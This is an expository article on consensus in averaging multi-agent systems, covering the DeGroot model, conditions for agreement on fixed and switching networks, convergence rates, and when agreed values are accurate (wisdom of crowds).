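# Consensus dynamics in averaging multi-agent systems: when local adaptation produces collective agreement and when it does not

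## What is an averaging system, and what counts as agreement?

An averaging system is a group of units that each hold a number and keep moving it towards the numbers held by some of the others. On a simple account of social influence, people who shift their opinions a little after hearing their friends form such a system. Other examples are thermometers that compare readings by radio and robots that turn to match the heading of nearby robots. No unit sees the whole group and none is in charge, yet all the numbers end up equal in many of these systems, though not in others. Psychologists, statisticians, control engineers and physicists have all studied why, and more than once they have rediscovered results already known in another field.

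### The rule, worked by hand

Each unit is an *agent*, and the number it holds is its *state*, written x_i for agent i. The state can also be a list of numbers, and then each entry follows the same rule separately. *Local adaptation* is the rule an agent uses to change its state based only on the states of its neighbours.

In the averaging rule, every agent divides a total weight of 1 among itself and its neighbours. The *weight matrix* W collects these choices in a table: the entry W_ij is the weight agent i gives to agent j, no entry is negative, and each row sums to 1. An agent's next state is the weighted average of the current states, using its own row of weights. For the whole group at once,

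x(t+1) = W x(t).

This is the DeGroot model, named after the statistician Morris DeGroot. Proskurnikov and Tempo (2017), in *A Tutorial on Modeling and Analysis of Dynamic Social Networks. Part I*, describe the weights as a finite resource that the agent distributes. An agent relies entirely on others if it gives itself no weight, and its value never changes if it gives itself all the weight.

The *influence graph* has a link from j to i whenever i gives j positive weight in the table, so links point in the direction of influence. Influence is *one-way* if i listens to j but j ignores i. A graph is *two-way* if every link from j to i is matched by a link from i to j, though the two weights may differ.

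In a line of three agents, each keeps weight 1/2 on itself. The two end agents give their other 1/2 to the middle agent, and the middle agent gives 1/4 to each end. The rows of W are (1/2, 1/2, 0), (1/4, 1/2, 1/4) and (0, 1/2, 1/2). The graph is two-way, although each end agent gives the middle agent twice the weight it gets back.

The agents start at states (0, 0, 1). The left agent averages 0 and 0 and stays at 0. The middle agent computes 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.25. The right agent computes 1/2 × 0 + 1/2 × 1 = 0.5. All three update simultaneously from the old states, so the new states are (0, 0.25, 0.5). The next two rounds give (0.125, 0.25, 0.375) and (0.1875, 0.25, 0.3125). The *spread*, the gap between the largest and smallest states, started at 1 and halved in each of these three rounds.

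There is a version in continuous time. Since an agent's weights sum to 1, its change in one round equals the sum of W_ij (x_j − x_i) over its neighbours: each neighbour pulls, in proportion to its weight and its distance. If the rounds become very short, this turns into

dx_i/dt = Σ_j a_ij (x_j − x_i),

where a_ij is now a rate, and the rates need not sum to 1. The psychologist Robert Abelson proposed this form for opinions. Using the off-diagonal weights of the line as rates, the three agents set off from (0, 0, 1) at speeds 0, 0.25 and −0.5, the same figures as the changes in the first round above. After that the two versions part slightly, because in continuous time the pulls weaken as soon as the agents begin to move.

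### Opinions, headings and thermometers

In an averaging system, how the states change depends only on the differences between them. Adding a constant to every state, or multiplying every state by the same factor, shifts or rescales the whole run without otherwise changing it. *Heterophilious Dynamics Enhances Consensus* (Motsch and Tadmor, 2013) builds a general framework on that assumption, covering both opinion and flocking models.

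If three colleagues on the line estimate a project's chance of finishing on time at 0.5, 0.5 and 0.9, their estimates after one round of talk are 0.5, 0.6 and 0.7. Three robots heading at 0, 0 and 40 degrees turn to 0, 10 and 20 degrees. Three thermometer readings of 20, 20 and 21 degrees become 20, 20.25 and 20.5 degrees.

The same equation describes all three systems, but the weights W mean something different in each. For the colleagues, W is a hypothesis about how people treat each other's views, and it may be false. For the thermometers, an engineer chooses W and can choose it to get a particular answer. For the robots, W may change from one round to the next because their neighbours depend on their positions, which change as they move. Headings are also harder to average, since the plain average of 350 and 10 degrees is 180, the opposite of the sensible answer. This problem doesn't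 arise when the headings stay within a narrow range that doesn't cross 0 degrees.

### Where the idea came from

The social psychologist John French introduced a special case in 1956 to measure social power, meaning a person's ability to sway a group. In his model, each agent's new opinion is the plain mean of its own opinion and the opinions it can see. On the three-agent line, the middle agent would then give 1/3 to everyone, and (0, 0, 1) would become (0, 1/3, 1/2). French stated conditions for unanimity without proving them, and the graph theorist Frank Harary later corrected and proved them.

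In 1974, DeGroot arrived at the same procedure from statistics. He studied how several experts, each with a probability distribution over the same outcomes, might agree on one distribution. According to Proskurnikov and Tempo, earlier work had defined the experts' consensus as the equilibrium of a betting game, which had to be computed by optimisation, and a later heuristic replaced the optimisation with weighted averaging. DeGroot allowed any weights and repeated the averaging, without requiring any expert to know what the whole panel thinks.

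In the 1980s researchers applied the idea to computing. *Convergence Theories of Distributed Iterative Processes* (Bertsekas, Tsitsiklis and Athans, 1984) surveyed methods in which several processors work on one problem without a shared clock, and with messages that may arrive late. In its model, two processors can hold separate estimates of the same quantity and merge them by a weighted average. One application was a set of sensors that must produce a final estimate without sending all their raw data to a centre. Tsitsiklis's doctoral thesis, *Problems in decentralized decision making and computation* (1985), belongs to the same line of work. In *Convergence Speed in Distributed Consensus and Averaging*, Olshevsky and Tsitsiklis later described a single "agreement algorithm", crediting DeGroot with the case of fixed weights and the 1980s work with the case of changing weights and agents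 that update at different times.

A third line of work came from physics. In 1995 Vicsek, Czirók and colleagues, in *Novel Type of Phase Transition in a System of Self-Driven Particles*, simulated points moving at constant speed across a square. At every step, each point takes the average direction of all points within a fixed radius, including itself, plus a random change in angle. When the points were dense and the random changes small, nearly all of them came to move in the same direction, which nothing in the set-up favoured. Their rule averages the sines and cosines of the angles, so it avoids the error of averaging headings of 350° and 10° to 180°. The plain averaging equation is a simplified, linear version of this rule.

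### Five ways a run can go

*Consensus* means that all states converge to one common value. Proskurnikov and Tempo, like most writers in the field, say a system reaches consensus only if this happens from every starting point. Otherwise every averaging system would qualify, since agents that start out equal stay equal.

*Average consensus* also requires the common value to be the mean of the starting states. The line doesn't meet this condition. Starting from (0, 0, 1), the middle agent stays at 0.25 from the first round on and the ends converge to it, but the mean of the starting states is 1/3. The next section explains why the value is 0.25. The difference might not matter to three colleagues, but it probably would to an engineer with three equally good thermometers, because the network would settle on 20.25 degrees when the best estimate from the readings is 20.33.

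A group can also split into *clusters*, sets of agents that end at the same value while others end elsewhere. Two pairs of agents with no link between the pairs will do this. A split can also develop during the run. Motsch and Tadmor spread 100 agents evenly between 0 and 10 and let each one respond only to agents within distance 1. The agents ended in four separate groups.

In *fixed disagreement without clusters*, every state settles, but no groups form around shared values. Proskurnikov and Tempo give the smallest example, a line of three agents. The two end agents keep all their weight on themselves, and the middle agent gives weight 1/3 to each agent, including itself. If the ends start at 0 and 1 and the middle agent starts at 0, the middle agent moves to 1/3, then to 4/9, and converges to 1/2. The three agents therefore settle at different values.

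The last possibility is *endless motion*. If two agents start at 0 and 1 and each gives all its weight to the other, they swap states every round forever. On a fixed network, the states always settle if every agent keeps some weight on itself. The continuous-time equation with fixed rates also always settles.

These are statements about the limit, and a finite run can be misleading. Suppose two agents each give weight 0.999 to their own value and 0.001 to the other's. They are certain to reach consensus, but the gap between their values shrinks by only 0.2 per cent a round. After a hundred rounds about 82 per cent of the gap is left, and an observer would think the agents had settled on different values.

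### Agreement is not accuracy

The definition of consensus does not require the group to agree on something true. If a thousand people all give their whole weight to one member of the group, they agree after one round on whatever that person initially believed.

*Naïve Learning in Social Networks and the Wisdom of Crowds* (Golub and Jackson, 2010) makes the distinction exact. Each agent starts with an independent, noisy guess that equals the true value on average, and the agents then average until they agree. Golub and Jackson call a growing sequence of such societies *wise* if the agreed value converges to the truth as the number of agents increases. They prove that this happens if and only if the most influential agent's weight in the final value shrinks to zero, because errors cancel only if no agent's error keeps a lasting share of that value.

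Agreement can be inaccurate even among many agents if one of them is a hub. Suppose one agent has two-way links with all the others, who have no links among themselves, and everyone weights themselves and each neighbour equally. The hub's initial value then has a weight of more than one third in the final value however many agents join, so its error never averages out. Golub and Jackson also found that agreement can be fast or slow and accurate or inaccurate in any combination, so its speed does not indicate its accuracy.

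### Consensus in distributed computing

Computer scientists use the word "consensus" for a different task, in which each of a set of processes must announce a decision. *On the fundamental limitations of performance for distributed decision-making in robotic networks* (Rossi and Pavone, 2014) lists the usual requirements: no two processes decide differently (agreement); if all start with the same value and nothing fails, they decide on that value (validity); and every process eventually decides (termination). Averaging meets the validity condition, since the average of equal numbers is that number, but it meets the other two only approximately. On the three-agent line, the spread is 1/1024 after ten rounds and never reaches zero, so someone has to choose a tolerance at which to stop.

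Averaging can also be slower than exact methods. Rossi and Pavone compared methods for 50 robots on a static network in which a message takes about 10 milliseconds. The best exact methods take time proportional to the number of robots, here roughly half a second. Averaging can take time proportional to the square of that number, here as much as 25 seconds. Its advantage is that each agent stores and sends only one number. In flooding, a simple exact method in which agents pass on every value they have heard, a single message may carry the values of almost the whole group. Rossi and Pavone say averaging may be the better choice if bandwidth is short and speed does not matter much.

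Faults also affect the two problems differently. Fischer, Lynch and Paterson (1982) proved in *Impossibility of Distributed Consensus with One Faulty Process* that when processes with no common timing must agree on a binary value, every protocol might run for ever, even if only one process is faulty. The theorem does not apply to averaging, because no agent ever has to declare a final decision. But a single faulty agent can make the whole network agree on a wrong value. A thermometer that jams at 21 degrees and keeps broadcasting behaves like an agent that puts all its weight on itself. If it is the only such agent and its readings reach every other agent, directly or through others, the whole network converges to 21.

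### Following agents or following the population

The models so far track each agent individually, and Proskurnikov and Tempo call such models microscopic. A *macroscopic description* instead tracks the fraction of the population whose states fall in each range, and how those fractions change. They compare the two approaches to the two ways of studying a fluid, which are following a particle and measuring the flow past a fixed point. Microscopic models work for groups of any size, while macroscopic ones suit very large groups, where nobody could list the weights and individuals hardly matter.

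Whether a system counts as settled can depend on whether we track individual agents or the distribution of their values. If a million pairs of agents swap 0 and 1 forever, every agent changes its value in each round, but the distribution stays the same, with half the agents at 0 and half at 1.

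## Why does repeated averaging on a fixed network lead to agreement, and on what value?

On the three-agent line, the spread halves every round and the states converge to 0.25. Two standard proofs show that this must happen. One compares the weights that different agents use and gives a guaranteed rate of agreement. The other uses eigenvalues and also gives the agreed value.

### Why the spread shrinks

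The *convex hull* of a set of numbers is the smallest interval that contains them all. Every new state is a weighted average of old states, so it lies inside their convex hull. The largest state therefore never rises and the smallest never falls, so the spread never grows. If the states are vectors, their convex hull is the smallest convex region that contains them. New states still lie inside it, and the spread still never grows.

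This does not prove agreement, because a spread that never grows might never shrink. Golub and Jackson give an informal, incomplete argument that it shrinks: some agent with the lowest belief listens to someone with a higher one, and some agent with the highest belief listens to someone with a lower one, so the two extremes approach each other. Two agents who swap states every round also fit this description, but they never agree. A proof needs something more, and Motsch and Tadmor use the amount of weight that two agents place on the same sources.

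The overlap between two agents i and j is the sum, over all agents k, of the smaller of the weights that i and j give k. It is 1 if i and j use identical weights and 0 if they give weight to no agent in common. On the three-agent line, the left agent's weights are (1/2, 1/2, 0) and the right agent's are (0, 1/2, 1/2), so their overlap is 1/2, all of it on the middle agent. The middle agent's weights are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), so its overlap with either end is 3/4.

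Let η be the smallest overlap between any two agents:

η = min over i, j of Σ_k min(W_ik, W_jk).

Then one round of averaging leaves a spread of at most (1 − η) times the old one. The weights of agents i and j can each be split into the part they have in common and a remainder. The common part adds the same amount to both new states, so it cancels in their difference. Each remainder sums to 1 minus the overlap, so agent i's remainder contributes at most that amount times the largest state, and agent j's contributes at least that amount times the smallest. The gap between their new states is therefore at most (1 − overlap) times the old spread. This holds for every pair, including the two agents that end the round farthest apart, which proves the claim.

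Motsch and Tadmor trace this estimate back to Dobrushin. On the three-agent line η is 1/2, so the spread at least halves every round, and from (0, 0, 1) it halves exactly. If η is positive, the spread goes to zero. The largest state never rises and the smallest never falls, so both converge, and because the spread goes to zero, they converge to the same number. In continuous time, if each agent's weights sum to 1 and the agents adjust at an overall rate α, the spread shrinks at a relative rate of at least αη.

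In most large networks, though, η is zero, because some two agents have no source in common. For example, in a line of four agents, let each agent keep weight 1/2, with the ends giving 1/2 to their only neighbour and the two inner agents giving 1/4 to each side. The first agent listens to agents 1 and 2 and the last to agents 3 and 4, so their overlap is 0 and the estimate doesn't guarantee that the spread shrinks. It does if we take two rounds together. After two rounds, the first agent's state weights the starting states by (3/8, 1/2, 1/8, 0), and the last agent's by (0, 1/8, 1/2, 3/8). Their overlap is now 1/4, the smallest of any pair, so every two rounds remove at least a quarter of the spread. In general, agreement follows if, after some number of rounds, one agent's starting state has positive weight in every agent's current state.

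### The same fact from eigenvalues

After t rounds the states are x(t) = W^t x(0), where W^t is the product of t copies of W. The entry of W^t in row i and column j is the weight of agent j's starting state in agent i's state after t rounds. The agents therefore reach agreement from every starting point exactly when the rows of W^t become identical as t grows.

An *eigenvector* of W is a pattern of states that one round of averaging multiplies by a single number, its *eigenvalue*. If all agents hold the same state, averaging changes nothing, so this pattern has eigenvalue 1. No eigenvalue can be larger than 1 in absolute value, because an average is never larger in absolute value than the largest of its inputs.

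The three-agent line has two other patterns. Starting from (1, 0, −1), one round gives (1/2, 0, −1/2), so the eigenvalue is 1/2. Starting from (1, −1, 1), one round gives (0, 0, 0), so the eigenvalue is 0. Any starting point is a mixture of the three patterns, and in particular

(0, 0, 1) = 1/4 × (1, 1, 1) − 1/2 × (1, 0, −1) + 1/4 × (1, −1, 1).

Each round leaves the first part alone, halves the second and wipes out the third. From the first round on, the states are therefore

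x(t) = (1/4 − (1/2)^(t+1), 1/4, 1/4 + (1/2)^(t+1)).

At t = 3 this gives (0.1875, 0.25, 0.3125), matching the hand calculation. The spread at round t is (1/2)^t, and all three values converge to 0.25.

The argument works for any W in which eigenvalue 1 occurs once and all the others are smaller than 1 in absolute value. If W has too few eigenvectors to build every starting point, extra factors that grow like powers of t appear, but the shrinking powers of the eigenvalues outweigh them. The *Perron–Frobenius theorem*, which covers matrices without negative entries, gives network conditions that guarantee these eigenvalues. If influence can travel from every agent to every other, directly or through intermediaries, then eigenvalue 1 occurs exactly once. If the network is also free of a kind of regular cycle, defined below, all other eigenvalues are strictly smaller in absolute value, and W^t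 tends to a matrix with identical rows.

Proskurnikov and Tempo point out that the same matrix also describes a random walk, in which a walker at agent i moves to agent j with probability W_ij. The probability that a walker who started at i is at j after t steps equals the weight of j's starting state in i's state after t rounds of averaging. If the rows of W^t become identical as t grows, the walker's probability of being at each agent after many steps no longer depends on where the walk began.

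### Which fixed networks reach consensus

Perron–Frobenius covers networks in which everyone influences everyone, but agreement needs less. Bullo (2022), in *Lectures on Network Systems*, proves the exact condition for any fixed network, and Proskurnikov and Tempo state the same one. It has two parts:

- There is at least one agent whose influence reaches all the others, directly or through a chain of links.
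- The group of all such agents is not periodic.

We call this group the core. No outsider influences anyone in the core, because an outsider who did would reach the whole network through that member and would therefore belong to the core. The core is *periodic* if the lengths of all the loops of influence within it share a common divisor greater than 1. An agent that gives itself some weight forms a loop of length 1, so a core with at least one such agent is not periodic.

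Self-weight is not necessary, however. In an example from Golub and Jackson, agent 1 gives weight 1/2 to each of agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. Agents 1 and 2 form a loop of length 2, and all three agents form a loop of length 3. These lengths have no common divisor above 1, so the group reaches consensus. If agent 3 listens to agent 1 instead, every loop has an even length, and a group that starts at (0, 1, 1) alternates between that state and (1, 0, 0) forever.

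The overlap argument shows why the two conditions are enough. Suppose c is an agent in the core. The lengths of the loops through c have no common divisor greater than 1, so the loops can be combined into a round trip of any sufficiently large length. For example, loops of length 2 and 3 can be combined to give every length from 2 upwards. Chains of links lead from c to every agent, so after some number of rounds m, c's starting state has positive weight in every agent's state. Every pair of agents therefore overlaps over m rounds, and each block of m rounds shrinks the spread by at least the same factor.

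This condition depends on which weights are positive, not on how large they are, so a weight of 0.001 on a neighbour counts the same as a weight of 0.5. If every agent keeps some weight on itself, the condition reduces to its first part, which is the result Harary proved for French's model.

If no agent reaches everyone, the network contains at least two *closed groups*, meaning groups whose members listen only to one another. If one group starts at 0.2 and the other at 0.8, they cannot agree because no information passes between them. *Consensus*, a textbook chapter on networked agents, uses this argument to show that no rule could make them agree if agents use only what they receive from their neighbours. Bullo gives a real example, in which the recorded social relations among 18 novices in an American monastery form a network with two closed groups.

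If the closed groups are not periodic, agents outside them settle at values between those of the groups. Suppose a fifth agent watches two closed pairs, one settled at 0.2 and the other at 0.8. It keeps weight 1/2 on itself and gives 3/8 to the first pair and 1/8 to the second. The effect of its starting state fades over time, and it settles at 3/4 × 0.2 + 1/4 × 0.8 = 0.35.

The two agents who swap states break the second condition. Their only loop has length 2, and their weight matrix, with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0), has eigenvalues 1 and −1. The difference between their states corresponds to the eigenvalue −1, so it changes sign every round and never shrinks. If each agent keeps even a small weight ε on its own state, the second eigenvalue becomes −(1 − 2ε). The states still jump back and forth, but by a smaller amount each time, and the pair converges to agreement.

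### The agreed value

The agreed value comes from a weighted sum of the states that does not change during the run. Suppose there are non-negative weights π_1, …, π_n that sum to 1 and satisfy πW = π. A row vector with this property is a *left eigenvector* of W with eigenvalue 1. Then

Σ π_i x_i(t+1) = πW x(t) = π x(t) = Σ π_i x_i(t),

so the sum keeps its starting value for ever. Once all agents hold the same number c, the sum equals c, because the weights add to 1. Hence

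c = Σ π_i x_i(0).

Under the consensus condition, there is exactly one such π, and every row of W^t approaches it as t grows. For the three-agent line, π = (1/4, 1/2, 1/4). The left agent's entry, for instance, is 1/4 × 1/2 from its weight on itself plus 1/2 × 1/4 from the middle agent's weight on it, which adds up to 1/4. Starting from (0, 0, 1), the agents agree on 1/4 × 0 + 1/2 × 0 + 1/4 × 1 = 0.25.

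The number π_i is agent i's *influence*. The equation πW = π means that π_i = Σ_j π_j W_ji, so an agent's influence is the sum of the influences of those who listen to it, each multiplied by the weight they give it. Attention from an influential agent therefore counts for more than attention from a less influential one. Golub and Jackson note that Google's PageRank ranks web pages by a closely related calculation, with links in place of weights.

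In a two-way network where every agent splits its weight equally among everyone it listens to, an agent's influence is proportional to the number of agents it listens to, counting itself if it listens to itself. In French's version of the line, the ends listen to two agents each and the middle to three, so π = (2/7, 3/7, 2/7), and the starting values (0, 0, 1) lead to agreement at about 0.286. In Bullo's example, four wireless sensors average 2, 4, 3 and 3 readings respectively, including their own, so their influences are 1/6, 1/3, 1/4 and 1/4.

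Agents outside the core have no influence on the agreed value. In an example from *Consensus*, five agents start at 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. Agents 1 and 2 listen only to each other, while the other three each listen to several agents. The group agrees on 1.5, the mean of the first two states, although the mean of all five is 3. Bullo gives a network of who asked whom for advice among 21 managers in a manufacturing firm. Only some of the managers belong to its core, so if all 21 repeatedly averaged their opinions, the starting opinions of the rest would not affect the final one.

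The agreed value is the plain mean for every starting point exactly when each column of W also sums to 1, meaning that every agent receives as much total weight as it gives. Then π = (1/n, …, 1/n). This holds whenever each pair of agents give each other equal weight, but it can also hold when links run one way. For example, Bullo's robots in cyclic pursuit form a ring in which each robot gives weight 1/2 to itself and 1/2 to the next, and they reach the exact mean.

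An engineer can use this to make the three thermometers agree on the mean of their readings, 20.33 degrees, instead of 20.25. If neighbours give each other weight 1/3 and each agent keeps the rest for itself, the rows of the weight matrix become (2/3, 1/3, 0), (1/3, 1/3, 1/3) and (0, 1/3, 2/3). Because the columns also sum to 1, readings of 20, 20 and 21 now converge to 20.33. Agreement is slower, however, because the second-largest eigenvalue rises from 1/2 to 2/3.

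### How fast

Disagreement is a mixture of patterns that shrink at different rates, and the slowest one eventually dominates. The *second eigenvalue*, the second-largest in absolute value, therefore sets the long-run speed. If it is λ, disagreement falls by a factor of about |λ| a round, and the time it takes to halve is

halving time = ln 2 / (−ln |λ|).

Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026, *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*) used this formula as their benchmark and measured halving times close to its predictions. The formula gives a halving time of one round for the three-agent line and about 1.7 rounds for the repaired thermometers. For two agents who each keep weight 0.999 on their own value, λ is 0.998 and the halving time is about 346 rounds.

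The shape of the network can make an enormous difference. In a complete network where each of n agents gives weight 1/n to everyone, all agents compute the same average and agree after one round, whatever n is. The second eigenvalue is 0. In a ring where each agent gives 1/3 to itself and 1/3 to each of its two neighbours, the second eigenvalue is (1 + 2 cos(2π/n))/3, with π here the ordinary constant. The halving times are then:

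| Agents | Second eigenvalue, ring | Halving time, ring | Time to agree, complete network |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.873 | 5.1 rounds | 1 round |
| 100 | 0.99868 | 527 rounds | 1 round |
| 1,000 | 0.999987 | about 52,700 rounds | 1 round |

Agreement takes about a hundred times as long on a ring ten times as large. A ring of 100 agents needs about 3,500 rounds to reduce disagreement to 1 per cent of its starting size.

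Agreement on a complete network can be slower than this when agents put a lot of weight on their own values. If 100 agents each keep weight 0.9 and spread the remaining 0.1 evenly over the other 99, the halving time is about 6.5 rounds. Bottlenecks between groups also slow agreement. Suppose 100 agents form two groups of 50, and each agent spreads 0.99 of its weight evenly over its own group and 0.01 over the other. Each group agrees internally after one round, but the second eigenvalue is 0.98, so the gap between the groups takes about 34 rounds to halve. Golub and Jackson likewise conclude from a range of convergence results that insular societies agree slowly and cohesive ones quickly.

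The second eigenvalue, λ, describes the eventual rate of convergence but can mislead about the early rounds, especially when influence runs one way. Suppose 100 agents stand in a queue, where the first never changes its state and each of the others copies the agent in front. Every eigenvalue except the first is 0, yet agreement is not immediate. If the first agent starts at 1 and the rest at 0, the spread stays at 1 until the last agent changes to 1 in round 99. Two-way networks with symmetric weights avoid this problem because disagreement, measured as the root-mean-square distance from the mean, is multiplied by at most |λ| in every round.

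The overlap estimate can be computed directly from the weights, and it still applies when the weights change from round to round. But on a ring of ten agents the overlap over one round is 0, so the estimate gives no halving time, while the second eigenvalue gives the correct one of 5.1 rounds.

### Continuous time and algebraic connectivity

In continuous time, the equation for the whole group is dx/dt = −Lx, where L is the *Laplacian* matrix. Its diagonal entry L_ii is the sum of agent i's rates a_ij, and its other entries are −a_ij. States that are all equal do not change, so L always has the eigenvalue 0, and every other eigenvalue has a positive real part. Disagreement can therefore fade but not grow. Periodic groups can still agree, because agents who move gradually towards each other can't jump past each other. Proskurnikov and Tempo show that 0 occurs only once as an eigenvalue exactly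 when some agent's influence reaches everyone. This condition is necessary and sufficient for consensus in continuous time.

If the rates are symmetric, so that a_ij = a_ji, the pulls between any two agents cancel and the mean stays fixed. Let V be the sum of squared distances from that mean. Motsch and Tadmor's calculation shows that

dV/dt = −Σ_ij a_ij (x_i − x_j)² ≤ −2 λ_2 V,

where λ_2 is the second-smallest eigenvalue of L, the *algebraic connectivity*. The root-mean-square distance from the mean therefore decays at least as fast as e^(−λ_2 t), and its halving time is at most ln 2 / λ_2. Note that the direction is reversed: a small second eigenvalue of W means fast agreement, but a small algebraic connectivity means slow agreement.

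The inequality holds because λ_2 is the smallest possible value of the ratio ½ Σ_ij a_ij (x_i − x_j)² / Σ_i x_i² over all states with mean zero. If a two-way network splits into two unconnected pieces, each piece can hold its own constant value, which makes the numerator zero, and so λ_2 is zero. Adding a link can only add to the numerator, so it never lowers λ_2. With a rate of 1 on every link, λ_2 is 100 for a complete network of 100 agents and about 0.0039 for a ring of 100, so the halving times are about 0.007 and 176 time units. Part of this gap is due to the number of links, since each agent has 99 neighbors in the complete network and two on the ring.

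### Is the agreed value accurate?

Write the noisy starting guesses in Golub and Jackson's model as x_i(0) = μ + e_i, where μ is the true value and the independent errors e_i have variance s². The agreed value is then μ + Σ π_i e_i, and its error variance is

s² × Σ π_i².

The sum of squared influences is smallest when all influences are equal, and the variance is then s²/n, the same as for the plain mean. For the three-agent line the sum is 1/16 + 1/4 + 1/16 = 3/8, compared with 1/3 for the plain mean, so three thermometers on the line give about the same precision as a plain mean of 2.7 thermometers.

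The line loses accuracy because repeated averaging counts some measurements more often than others. Golub and Jackson note that the first update follows Bayes' rule if errors are normally distributed and agents weight each source by its precision. But in later rounds, an agent hears the same information again through different neighbours and treats it as new.

In a large group, accuracy depends on the largest influence, π_max. Every π_i² is at most π_max × π_i, and the influences sum to 1, so

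π_max² ≤ Σ π_i² ≤ π_max.

The error variance shrinks to zero as the group grows if and only if π_max does. This equivalence is the core of Golub and Jackson's proof of their condition for wise societies. Their result also holds when agents' errors differ in size, as long as no agent is arbitrarily well informed.

The hub network, also called a star, breaks this condition. In Golub and Jackson's version, the central agent spreads a total weight δ evenly over the others, and each of the others gives the centre weight 1 − ε and keeps ε. The centre's influence is then (1 − ε)/(1 − ε + δ), whatever the number of agents. If δ and ε are both 1/2, the centre's influence is 1/2. With two outer agents, this is the three-agent line. With 1,000 outer agents, the error variance is just above s²/4, so the typical error is about half that of a single agent. The plain mean of all 1,001 measurements would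 have a typical error of about 3 per cent of a single agent's.

The centre's influence depends on the ratio of the weight each outer agent gives it to δ, the total weight it gives away. If both are 0.01, the centre's influence is again 1/2. For the star to be accurate, the weight each outer agent gives the centre has to be small compared with δ. If δ is 1/2 and each of 1,000 outer agents gives the centre 0.0005, the columns sum to 1 and the network converges to the plain mean. But the halving time rises from one round to about 1,386, because the outer agents give so little weight to the only agent that connects them.

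An agent can be influential without having many listeners. In another of Golub and Jackson's examples, the agents stand in a line, and each gives weight 1 − δ to the agent before it and δ to the agent after it. The first agent gives weight 1 − δ to itself. If δ is 1/4, influence falls by a factor of three at each step, and the first agent has about two thirds of the total influence, although only one other agent listens to it directly.

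They also give two conditions that together guarantee accuracy in a growing society. *Balance* requires that no small group receives unboundedly more weight from the rest of society than it gives back. The star with fixed δ and ε violates this condition. *Minimal out-dispersion* requires that any small group above a certain size gives at least some fixed amount of weight to any set of agents that makes up nearly all of society. The line with geometric influence satisfies balance but violates minimal out-dispersion, because its agents listen only to their immediate neighbours.

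These results concern very large groups that average until they agree, but real groups may be small or stop early. The variance formula shows that unequal influence can sometimes reduce the error in a small group. If the middle thermometer on the line has half the error variance of the others, the best possible weights are (1/4, 1/2, 1/4), which are the influences that the original weights produce. The error variance is then 0.25 s², against 0.28 s² for the plain mean. *How social influence affects the wisdom of crowds in influence networks* (2022) examines when influence improves the accuracy of a finite group's estimate and when it undermines it.

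Stopping early can also change the answer. *Finite-time influence systems and the Wisdom of Crowd effect* (2019) shows that staying accurate after a finite number of rounds is different from staying accurate in the limit. A slow star network illustrates the difference. Suppose 1,000 outer agents each give the centre weight 0.001, and the centre gives them a total weight of 0.001. The centre's influence on the final value is 1/2. But after ten rounds, its starting state makes up only about 1 per cent of the average opinion, which is therefore still nearly as accurate as it was at the start. After 1,000 rounds, that share is about 43 per cent.

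Golub and Jackson's result also assumes that everyone starts with a measurement. *Naive Learning with Uninformed Agents* (2016) lets some agents begin with no opinion. The network then divides into regions, one for each informed agent, and the weight of an informed agent's measurement in the final value depends on the size of its region and how well connected the agents there are. As a result, the final value may reflect only a fraction of the available information, even in a network where it would reflect all of it under the standard model.

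## Does agreement survive when the network keeps changing?

The groups in the last section used the same weights in every round. But radio links drop out and moving robots meet new neighbours, so the weight matrix may differ from round to round. If W(t) is the matrix in round t, the states after t rounds are

x(t) = W(t−1) … W(1) W(0) x(0),

which is a product of different matrices instead of a power of one. Agreement often survives this change, but the eigenvalues of the separate matrices no longer show whether it does.

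### Why eigenvalues stop helping

A group that alternates between two networks can fail to agree even if either network alone would bring it to consensus. In one network from the last section, agent 1 gives weight 1/2 to each of agents 2 and 3, agent 2 listens only to agent 1, and agent 3 listens only to agent 2. Call its matrix A. The second eigenvalue of A is about 0.71 in absolute value, so in the long run disagreement halves every two rounds. Let B be the matrix of the same network with agents 1 and 2 swapped. B has the same eigenvalues, so a group that always uses B also agrees. But if the group starts at (0, 1, 1) and alternates between the two, A produces (1, 0, 1) and B turns that back into (0, 1, 1), so the group repeats these two states forever.

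Switching between networks can also produce consensus when none of them would alone. Suppose agents 1 and 2 replace their states with their average in odd rounds, agents 2 and 3 do the same in even rounds, and the remaining agent keeps its state. Each network alone fails because it isolates one agent. When they alternate, the states go from (0, 1, 1) to (0.5, 0.5, 1) and then to (0.5, 0.75, 0.75). The spread between the highest and lowest states falls from 1 to 0.25, and every further pair of rounds divides it by four again.

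If the networks alternate regularly, we can still find the eigenvalues of the product over one full cycle, but a sequence that never repeats has no such cycle.

The formula for the agreed value fails too, because each W(t) may have its own influence weights π. Suppose two agents start at 0 and 1 and take turns moving halfway to the other. If the agent at 0 moves first, they agree on 2/3, and if the agent at 1 moves first, they agree on 1/3. The agreed value therefore depends on the order of the moves, even with the same links and weights.

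### Contact within a fixed window

Vicsek and colleagues had shown only in simulation that moving points align their headings. Jadbabaie, Lin and Morse (2003), in *Coordination of Groups of Mobile Autonomous Agents Using Nearest Neighbor Rules*, gave a theoretical explanation for the linear version of the rule, which uses plain averages. As *Multi-agent coordination using nearest neighbor rules* restates their result, all headings converge to one if, for some fixed T, the combined links of any T successive rounds form a connected network, even if the network is disconnected in every round.

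Their links run both ways, since two points within the same radius of each other are both neighbours. Moreau (2018), in *Time-dependent unidirectional communication in multi-agent systems*, a paper whose results first reached a journal in 2005, removed this restriction. In his model every agent keeps some weight on itself, and every positive weight stays above a fixed minimum. He proved two theorems:

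- With one-way links, the group reaches consensus if there is a fixed window length such that, in every window, the combined links let one agent reach all the others. This agent may differ from window to window.
- With two-way links, no fixed window is necessary. The group reaches consensus if the combined network from every moment onwards is connected, however long the gaps between contacts become.

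The proof for one-way links tracks the convex hull of the agents' states. As on a fixed network, the largest state never rises and the smallest never falls. Because every agent keeps some weight on its own state, an agent below the current maximum can never reach that value, and the same holds for the minimum. So the set of agents at each of these values can only lose members.

In each window, some agent k reaches everyone. If k is not at the maximum, then at some point in the window an agent at the maximum listens to someone lower, and its value falls. If k is at the maximum, it is not at the minimum, so by the same argument an agent leaves the minimum. Each window therefore removes at least one agent from one of the two extremes. After n − 1 windows, no agent remains at one of the extremes, and the hull is strictly smaller. Because the weights stay above a fixed positive bound, every such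 block of windows removes at least a fixed share of the spread, so the spread goes to zero.

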